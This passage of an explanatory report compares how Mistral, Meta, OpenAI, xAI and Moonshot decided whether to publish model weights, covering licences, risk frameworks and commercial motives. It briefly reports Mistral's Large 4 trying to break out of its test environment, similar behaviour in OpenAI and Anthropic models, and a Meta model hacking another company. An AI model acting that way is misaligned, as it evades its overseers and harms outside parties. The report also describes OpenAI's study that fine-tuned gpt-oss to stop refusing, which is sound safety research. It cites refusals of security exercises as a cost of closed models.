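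Mistral also counts fewer refusals as an advantage. It reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a test of hacking skills, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused parts of the task. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that closed models can block this work. Hugging Face had the same problem when it investigated the break-in of July 2026.

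On the day of the release, Stock said "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," but added that once a model is out "it's impossible to contain access", according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He had also said that Large 4 tried to go beyond its test environment, which Mistral had expected and prevented. OpenAI and Anthropic saw similar behaviour in their most advanced models and restricted access to the versions with the strongest cyber skills. Mistral published Large 4's weights three weeks later, though the model is probably less capable than theirs.

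Mistral did withhold one version, a variant with broader abilities in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Only selected partners, among them Orange Cyberdefense, can use it. Mistral checks these partners first, and their contracts allow them to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to examine. This is the clearest case of Mistral withholding a model for what look like safety reasons. The restriction may also be commercially useful, since security companies are likely to pay for a tool that the public cannot download.

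## Meta: from open Llama to Muse

Mistral has to make money from its models and related services. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, could pay for its models with advertising, and from 2023 to 2025 it published the weights of its Llama flagships. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of their successor, Muse Spark. It published the weights of a version of Spark in October but has withheld those of a stronger model, Muse Wonder.

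| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights, with a condition for the largest companies |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion weights | Open weights, with a similar condition |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights, with a similar condition |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed, in Meta's own assistant |
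| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with an API for outside developers |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights, 42 billion used at each step | Open weights, Muse Model License |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |

### The case for giving Llama away

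Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it. From Llama 2 onwards it allowed commercial use, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for a licence. Few companies other than Meta's largest rivals were that big, and a start-up that grew past the limit later kept its rights. The Llama 2 licence also forbade using the model's output to improve any other language model, a rule that Meta loosened in 2024.

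Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the policy in a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it would for a closed developer. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quoted this argument a year later.

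Meta therefore lost no sales when a cloud company hosted Llama. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also gained influence over what other developers built, even though its closed rivals captured more revenue. Zuckerberg's argument holds as long as Meta sells no access to its models and its own products don't depend on having a better model than its rivals. Both conditions have since become doubtful.

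### Zuckerberg's caution in 2025

Llama 4 disappointed many users. Critics accused Meta of manipulating its test results, and a Meta executive denied that the company had trained the model on test questions (Fortune, 2026). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained the failure in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2026). He said Llama 3 had used up all the ideas Meta had in progress, so Llama 4 lacked the reasoning abilities and more efficient designs that other laboratories had been working on.

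In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta had no superintelligent model yet, so the warning was about later ones, and it left Meta free to close a model for safety or any other reason. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* reports that the 2024 argument dated from before Meta felt it was falling behind, and a closed model gives a company more control over how it earns money.

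### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

Spark was the first model from Wang's unit. On launch day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). He therefore did not present the closure as a permanent change of policy.

Meta's tests give one possible reason for withholding Spark's weights. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were added, because Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help an attacker. With safeguards, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower" and approved Spark for use in its assistant, Meta AI.

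Some of those safeguards work only on Meta's servers. Meta trained Spark to refuse dangerous requests, but it also watches for users who keep trying and for suspicious behaviour over long periods, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy. Spark gave safe answers to 98% of the requests in BioTIER, a test about biological weapons, but Meta measured this on the complete system rather than on the weights alone. Meta would have needed a separate safety case to publish the weights.

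But the same report weakens the safety explanation. Meta tested Spark on the steps that usually stop people from making such weapons, and compared it with three open models that it did not name. Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tests, and the best open model scored 53.3. On the biological tests, Spark scored 50.0 and the open model scored 56.3. Both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. At least by these measures, people could already download a model with roughly the same dangerous abilities.

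Hacking risk is unlikely to be why Meta withheld Spark's weights. Meta rated the model's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower, and Spark solved 65.4% of the exercises in Cybench, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 10 August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg came closest to explaining why the company had stopped releasing open models. "Now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running," he wrote, Meta would resume releasing some open models. This suggests the new unit had not been ready to publish weights, perhaps because it was still building its first models and the tests for them. He did not say that Spark had been too dangerous to release openly.

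Meta also had competitive reasons. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta was renting models from some of its rivals while it built its own. A closed Spark could improve Meta's apps without improving everyone else's. Spark could link to public posts on Instagram, Facebook and Threads. In Meta's own tests, it led all other models on a set of hard health questions, scoring 42.8% against 40.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *Life After Llama* interpreted the closed release as an investment in the abilities that mattered most for Meta's product plans, and reported concern among developers who had built on Llama.

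Meta then widened access in steps. In its June 2026 *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta approved another version of Spark for its assistant, with the same safeguards. A month later, it opened an API to outside developers, as its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains.

### The tests for an open model

Meta updated its release rules on the day it launched Spark and announced them in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff first test a model without its safeguards. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then assign the model one of three risk levels.

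Meta may release a model rated "moderate or lower" without special safeguards. A "high" rating means the model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Meta may release such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. Meta may not continue developing a model rated "critical" unless it can bring the risk within acceptable limits.

The tests are harder for an open model. Testers of a closed model consider attackers who try to trick it through the API, and for an open model they also consider attackers who can train it further. Meta says it will itself train an open model on the dangerous subjects to find out how much an attacker could get from it. In the framework's example of a pass mark for safeguards, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta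 may raise these marks when the kind of release increases the risk.

Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. The company wrote that the model showed strong safeguards in every measured risk category and met the thresholds for release.

Meta did not explain in its October announcement how the model passed. It had rated the first Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and attackers can undo safety training by fine-tuning the weights. Meta may have found that the new training held up against fine-tuning, or it may have judged the underlying model to be less dangerous than in April. It may also have changed the criteria, since the announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" rather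 than the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta published detailed results in the model card but had not yet released the full evaluation report, which it promised soon.

Meta had meanwhile changed who sets the criteria. In April, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk could approve a release, and the board had only general oversight. Zuckerberg wrote in August that independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. He acknowledged that the founder still controls Meta, and he urged other companies to adopt similar structures. The October announcement does not mention a board review.

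### What Meta gave away in October

Unlike Alibaba, Meta kept image input in its large open model, Spark Open, which accepts a million tokens. Meta says two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each can hold the model. The weights take up 816 GB at one byte each, so an owner would have to compress them to roughly that size or smaller. The pair of computers is expensive, but a small company could buy it, whereas most large open models need a cluster of servers.

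Meta also named seven services that offered hosted access on the first day, including Groq and Together AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the weights for download through their clouds.

The licence is less generous than the technical release. Meta described the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some can't. Meta didn't say which ones in its announcement. If the terms resemble those of Alibaba or Moonshot, the named hosts probably have agreements with Meta.

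Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it distilled from Spark, under Apache 2.0, a freer licence than any Llama had. According to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026), people can use it for coding agents and for reading screenshots, charts and documents. They can also republish it. One Hugging Face user, arpecious, has posted Glimmer's model card under another name, *Optime-30B*. With Glimmer and Spark, Meta now had much the same arrangement as Google's with Gemma and Gemini, except that Meta later opened a version of the larger model too.

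Meta released the open version ten weeks after the closed Spark 1.2. On 10 August, it had said that it would publish the weights in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta needed some of that time for the additional safety training. It also had a new reason for caution. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company only days before the 10 August statement.

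The delay was also commercially useful. Zuckerberg wrote in August that people always want the most advanced models, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was writing about competition between AI developers and between countries, but the same reasoning applies to a delayed release. Meta kept Spark 1.2 to itself for just over two months and now sells a newer version, Spark 1.3, through its API.

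### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Zuckerberg's August essay gave a different reason for openness from the one in his 2024 letter. He had introduced the theme two weeks earlier in a Wall Street Journal opinion article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026). In the essay he argued that nobody can align a single superintelligence with all of humanity, because people's values conflict and the system would have to favour some over others. In his view, safety would have to come from many people and organisations whose AI systems check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy.

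He illustrated this with a court case. Someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argued, one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, defenders could use it to repair their systems. He thought the greatest danger was a leading laboratory training powerful models and keeping them for itself.

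The comparison between courts and computer security is imperfect, because a trial has a judge and gives each side a turn, while a hacker can choose when to attack and needs only one flaw the defender has missed. Zuckerberg replied that defenders would have more computing power, and proposed giving the government early, partly trained versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems first. He also noted that Hugging Face had used open models to deal with its break-in. His argument depends on whether hospitals and small companies can repair flaws as quickly as attackers find them.

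He was less certain about biological weapons, but wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and he was willing to change strategy if harm began to appear. Waiting for harm to appear is a weaker plan for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot recall the copies. It is also less cautious than Meta's own framework, which requires safeguards before Meta releases a high-risk model.

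Zuckerberg argues for giving many people access to powerful AI, and open weights are only one way to do that. He expects billions of people to use free personal agents from Meta, with an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. He promised a private mode in which Meta could not see users' information, but those users would still depend on Meta's servers. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critical reply on Jeremy Daly's website, discusses this dependence under the heading "A terminal to the king's computer" and argues that Zuckerberg offered a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits or make companies liable for harm.

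Zuckerberg also asked for several changes in policy:

- He wanted the United States to let Americans use foreign open models, and to help American ones compete by easing restrictions on training data.
- He defended distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.
- He supported export controls on chips and faster construction of power plants and data centres.
- He preferred close cooperation with the government to a fixed review period. The Trump administration was introducing a voluntary 30-day review of new models, which he considered a long time, according to the Greek news site Reporter.

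Some of these policies would help Meta more than its closed rivals. Freedom to distil would favour Meta because a company that is behind has more to learn from other companies' models than the leaders do. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted. But Zuckerberg was not simply serving Meta's interests when he also opposed restrictions on Chinese open models, because those restrictions would have removed some of the strongest competition for Spark Open.

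### Does Meta open models when it is behind?

Many observers thought Meta returned to openness because it was falling behind its competitors. Ars Technica called the August announcements another reboot of a "struggling AI strategy". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not open their best models. Nolan suggested Meta might be trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short. Fortune reported that Spark 1.1 trailed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding test in July.

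This reading fits what Meta did in August but not in April. Meta was already behind when it closed Spark, and being behind even gave it a reason to do so, since it wanted to stop relying on its rivals. So its position relative to the closed leaders doesn't explain the change.

The gap between Spark and the best free models may explain more of Zuckerberg's decision to promise open weights for Spark 1.2. Between April and August, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Alibaba announced that it would open Qwen3.8-Max. Users would soon have two strong free models to choose from, which limited what Meta could charge for Spark. Zuckerberg made his promise one week after Alibaba's announcement and only five days after Spark 1.2 came out.

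Consistent with this, Meta claimed only that Spark Open was the most capable open-weight model from the United States. If Chinese companies already offered something better for free, Meta gave up little by publishing Spark Open. It could still attract customers who preferred an American model or worried that Washington might restrict Chinese ones.

The timing doesn't rule out Zuckerberg's explanation. His new unit may have become ready to test and publish open models in the summer, and he had promised more open models when Spark first appeared. But Nolan reported in August that Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta had on the market. By the time Meta published the weights, a little over nine weeks after promising to open its best model, it already had a more advanced one, Muse Wonder.

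### What a paid API and a $100 billion bet change

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models, but it now sells some access. Its developer site offers Spark through an API in public preview, a coding tool called Muse Code, and speech transcription at $0.18 an hour. If a customer moves from this API to another company's copy of Spark Open, Meta loses a sale, which could not have happened with Llama in 2024. Meta has taken a step toward the approach of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which earn a growing share of their revenue by controlling access to their best models, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

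The loss is probably still small, since the API is new, and advertising can go on paying for Meta's research. But the commercial conditions in the Muse licence suggest that Meta has begun to protect its API income, and its incentive to do so will grow if the API does. Meta could afford to be open because of advertising, yet Zuckerberg's August essay never mentions it (PPC Land, *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*).

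Meta's spending may be a stronger reason than its API for withholding weights. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) described the project that Zuckerberg entrusted to Wang as an AI bet of more than $100 billion. On a podcast in October, Zuckerberg and Wang explained why Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Llama 3.1-405B's training run cost $170 million, and although the two figures don't cover the same things, giving that model away was much easier to justify to shareholders.

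Meta's past spending is not a reason to close a finished model. Closing the model brings in more money only if people will pay for something they can't get elsewhere. The size of the investment matters more when Meta plans its next model, because it has to expect a return. With advertising, that return has to come from people using its apps more or from ads that work better. If the advantage comes mainly from the model, publishing the weights gives that advantage to rivals who did not pay to develop it.

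Bosworth, however, told Kantrowitz that having one of the best models isn't enough to win, and that Meta's strength is combining a model with products, distribution and a good consumer experience. If he is right, a rival who downloads Spark Open gets only one of the things Meta needs to succeed. The 2024 argument would then still hold for most of Meta's models, even with a paid API.

Meta seems to be acting on a narrower version of the 2024 argument, giving away models that no longer set its products apart while keeping the one that might. Zuckerberg promised in August to release "some" open models, but that does not commit Meta to releasing Muse Wonder, even after a delay.

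## OpenAI and xAI: a separate open model and retired flagships

Meta opened its large Muse model about ten weeks after launching the closed version. OpenAI instead built its open gpt-oss models separately from the ones it sells. xAI, which Elon Musk set up to develop the chatbot Grok, has published older versions of it. Musk also promised to open Grok 3 by early 2026, but xAI does not seem to have done so.

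### What gpt-oss could do

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion at each step, and it fits on one accelerator with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model has 21 billion weights and needs 16 GB, which many laptops have.

At the time, OpenAI's closed reasoning models included o3 and the cheaper o4-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) claimed that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on reasoning tests and that gpt-oss-20b performed about as well as the older o3-mini. An outside summary, *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weights models since GPT-2*, rated them a little lower, generally ahead of o3-mini but behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI was also about to replace its best closed models. As Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Releases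 Two Open-Weight Models Ahead of GPT-5* noted, the open models came out before GPT-5, which arrived later the same month.

OpenAI said it wanted the release to help smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed models, and to let customers keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also wanted people around the world to build on open models made in the United States. By then the strongest open models came from China, so this last reason was partly about competition between countries.

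OpenAI had no direct way to earn money from gpt-oss. It did not offer the model on its own API, and it arranged for Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller companies to host it from the first day. But it could gain indirectly, because it recommended its paid API to developers who wanted image input or built-in tools. It also made gpt-oss work with the same interface, so a developer could start with the free model and add a paid one without rewriting much code. The release probably cost OpenAI few sales, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already published models of similar ability.

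### The worst-case fine-tuning study

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss-120b in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how frequently a model refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do after an attacker has trained the refusals away. A team at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible, a process that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls "malicious fine-tuning".

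OpenAI's researchers assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To represent the most sophisticated attackers, they used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises like those in security competitions.

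Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below it too. For the biology comparison, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

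The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to the existing danger. This mattered more than it would for a closed model because OpenAI could do little after releasing the weights.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open models |
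|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | About level on two, slightly better on one, clearly better on one |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |
| Hacking exercises and simulated networks | Level or worse | No comparison |

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The released model refused to answer a set of written questions about biological threats and scored zero, while the fine-tuned version outscored human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after the team trained it specifically for that task.

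Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing helped with only 4% of the tasks. The model mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. No model, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but repeated attempts against a live system would be easy to notice.

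The team also checked whether filtering had worked. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini, with its refusals also removed, to do better in biology. The two models performed about equally well, and the researchers suggested that an attacker might therefore gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology.

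### How the study affected the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions on which the company partly based its decision. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach that level. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss-120b, or nearly as well.

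gpt-oss would have added more to what people could download if the Chinese companies had not published their models. If every developer compares its model only with the best free one, a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and advised developers to consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

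The study's researchers didn't fine-tune the other open models, so they probably exaggerated how much more gpt-oss could do after an attack. But they might also have underestimated the danger, because they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They also relied mostly on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. OpenAI employees tested their own company's model, although three outside groups of experts reviewed the method and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

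The study does not explain why OpenAI published gpt-oss but kept o3 closed. A commercial motive is plausible, since OpenAI had rated o3 below High too. But the researchers did not maliciously fine-tune o3, and doing so might have made it more dangerous than gpt-oss. OpenAI had a clearer safety reason to withhold its newest products, because it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology.

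### Closed releases since gpt-oss

OpenAI released no open successor to gpt-oss in the autumn of 2026. It announced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. It described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price, so it was using a cheaper closed model to compete for cost-conscious customers.

According to the theory in section 2, a company's free models should improve when its rivals' do. Google, Alibaba and Meta had all published newer small models by December 2026. OpenAI has less reason to keep up because it has no general cloud business that rents machines to people who download its models. It may also have gained most of what it wanted from the first release, including a reply to the complaint that it published nothing despite its name.

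### Grok-1 and Musk's dispute with OpenAI

Musk had made that complaint for years. He co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, and in early 2024 he sued it for abandoning its mission. OpenAI responded by publishing emails in which he appeared to accept a for-profit arm and some secrecy about its research. According to Data Phoenix's *xAI is releasing the base model weights and network architecture of Grok-1*, Musk promptly said that xAI would open Grok the following week.

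xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024 under Apache 2.0. The model has 314 billion weights, and xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes it as the "raw base model", the result of the first stage of training, which ended in October 2023. xAI had not yet trained it to hold a conversation. Paying subscribers to X, Musk's social network, used a version with that extra training, and xAI kept it closed. Verdict reported that the release also left out the training data and the chatbot's connection to live information.

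Verdict quoted Musk as saying that OpenAI had become "a closed-source, maximum-profit company" controlled by Microsoft. This criticism gave him a reason to release a model quickly, and publishing Grok-1 made the criticism more credible. xAI then kept its next models closed. In February 2025 Futurism called Musk's position hypocritical, pointing out that he had made four legal filings against OpenAI in 2024 alone while running his own company in much the same way.

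### Grok 2.5 and a stricter licence

xAI opened another model in August 2025, less than three weeks after gpt-oss came out. Musk called it Grok 2.5 and said it had been "our best model last year", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The files bear the name Grok 2. xAI had launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July, so the company was giving away a model that was already two generations old.

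For Grok 2, xAI published the finished model instead of the raw one it had released for Grok-1. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the final weights as available but not the base weights, training data or training code. The release was therefore more useful than Grok-1 to people who wanted a working chatbot, but less useful to researchers who wanted to train their own version from a base model.

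The licence is much stricter than Apache 2.0. According to ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, xAI can revoke it. Research and other non-commercial uses are free, and commercial users must follow xAI's rules. To stop competitors from distilling the model, the licence bars anyone from using the model or its output to train another general-purpose AI model, except to adapt Grok itself. Anyone who distributes the model must display the words "Powered by xAI".

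Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle, called the terms partly "anti-competitive". Musk had called the model "open source", but Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* argued that the licence did not meet any definition of the term. The article also noted that Musk had attacked OpenAI in May 2025 for being closed. OpenAI had since published gpt-oss under a licence with almost no conditions, so xAI's licence was now the more restrictive.

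Musk presented the release as a step towards openness, but others saw commercial reasons for it. Malik (2025), in *Elon Musk Open-Sources Old Grok AI Model To Woo Developers*, wrote that xAI wanted more developers to use its technology and hoped to narrow the gap with OpenAI and Google. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, described the release as part of an American effort to catch up with free Chinese models. Releasing an old model that few people would still pay for is a cheap way to attract attention, though the licence limited how much developers could do with it.

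### What happened to Grok 3

When Musk announced Grok 2.5, he wrote that xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", which meant around February 2026. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that he replied "Yes" when asked on X that month about opening the model. He gave no new date. TechBriefly said that xAI usually opens the previous generation once the newer one is stable.

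xAI had not released Grok 3's weights by late July 2026, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. That page only summarises a Reddit discussion, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the absence of any announcement. By September, *xAI models*, a personal website that tracks xAI's release notes, listed Grok 3 as retired. Customers could no longer buy access to the model, and apparently could not download it either.

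xAI did open other things in 2026. In January it published the recommendation algorithm that X uses to choose posts, and on 15 July it published the code of Grok Build, a tool that lets a model write and edit software on a programmer's computer. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) linked the July release to a privacy scandal. Researchers had found that earlier versions of the tool copied users' entire code repositories to xAI's servers without clear consent. Musk promised to delete the data.

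Programmers could now run Grok Build on their own machines without sending their code elsewhere, as Infobae wrote, but only if they connected it to a model that also ran locally. xAI had built the tool around Grok 4.5, whose weights are closed, so anyone using that model would still have to send some of their code elsewhere. Publishing the tool let outsiders check how it handled their files, and it cost xAI little because customers paid for the model.

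### Building a model to publish and publishing an old one

The two releases differed because OpenAI designed gpt-oss for people to run themselves, while xAI had built Grok 2.5 to run in its own data centres.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Grok 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 117 billion | 269.5 billion |
| Hardware needed | One accelerator with 80 GB of memory | Eight accelerators with more than 40 GB each |
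| Commercial use | Free under Apache 2.0 | Subject to xAI's rules, and xAI can revoke the licence |
| Downloads in a month, 2026 | More than 3 million | 7,813 |

The figures for Grok 2.5 come from its download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, as of August 2026, except for the number of weights, which appears on the copy xAI provides for Dell's machines. No company was hosting the model through Hugging Face at the time, although 92 people had asked for a host. The licence probably put off some hosts, and the hardware the model needs probably put off some users. Far better models were also free to download by 2026, but gpt-oss was a year old too and remained popular. The small size and permissive licence of gpt-oss probably explain much of the difference.

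A developer that builds a model for publication can decide in advance what to leave out. OpenAI left out image input and filtered the training data, and it had time to test what attackers might do with the model before anyone could download it. But a developer can choose what goes into a model more easily than it can choose what the model will be able to do. OpenAI cut back on biology data, yet the model knew about as much biology as one would expect without the cut.

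A retired flagship keeps the abilities it had as its developer's best product, including any that could be dangerous if misused. The developer has usually watched customers use the model for months, which may reveal problems that tests missed. But fixes to the hosted service do not reach the published weights unless the developer builds them in before release. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* noted that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial answers that xAI had to fix. xAI's download page explains how to install and run Grok 2.5 but reports no safety tests. OpenAI, by contrast, published a study of what gpt-oss could do after an attack.

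Publishing a separate model also lets OpenAI keep control of its paid ones. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, and it later renamed the tool Grok Build. In December the companies reached a new agreement with stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI could negotiate these terms because SpaceX wanted access to models it could not download. SpaceX could use gpt-oss without an agreement, and the model's Apache 2.0 license would not stop SpaceX from training Grok on its output.

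### When a delayed release is worth anything

By the reasoning in section 2, a company gives up very little when it opens a retired flagship. But a model that can no longer earn money is often of little use to anyone else, since people can download a better one. To attract outside developers, a company has to release a model while it is still competitive, which means giving up some revenue. Chinese companies that waited two weeks still gave people a model close to the best available, whereas xAI did not, because it waited until Grok 2.5 was two generations old.

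Delayed release also depends on a promise that outsiders cannot enforce. Musk announced the plan for Grok 3 in a post on X, and people who planned to build on the model had no claim against xAI when the date passed. A company that wanted to depend on Grok 3 for years would have been safer with gpt-oss, whose weights it could download immediately.

It is harder to explain why xAI would withhold Grok 3 after retiring it. The model no longer brought in subscriptions or API fees, so publishing it should have cost xAI almost no sales. xAI may have worried that the weights would reveal methods it still used in newer models, or that rivals would distil the model despite the licence. Preparing the files for release also takes work, and SpaceX was absorbing xAI that year. Safety may also have been a concern, but Musk did not mention it when he promised to publish the model.

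## Moonshot and DeepSeek: companies that open their best models

xAI opened Grok 2.5 when few people would still have paid for it. Three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish the weights of models that customers are still buying. None of them has a cloud, advertising or phone business like those that help to pay for Qwen, Llama and Gemma, so by the reasoning in section 2 they risk the most by giving a flagship away.

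Moonshot began with a closed model. Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, write that the first Kimi did so poorly that the company decided to open later generations. Moonshot gave up little revenue at first, because few people were paying for the closed model. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company until programmers found its open models cheap and good at coding. By July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times.

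### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, in which a developer trains an already capable model on practice tasks. It still has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at each step. Moonshot's download accepts images and video as well as text, whereas Alibaba removed image input from its large open model.

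The extra training helped most with long tasks. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro fourth among all models, open and closed, with a score of 55 on its Intelligence Index, against 44 for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, its score rose from 13% to 67%. It improved much less on hard exam questions, from 47% to 52%.

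Moonshot also cut its price by a third. Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) compares the rates.

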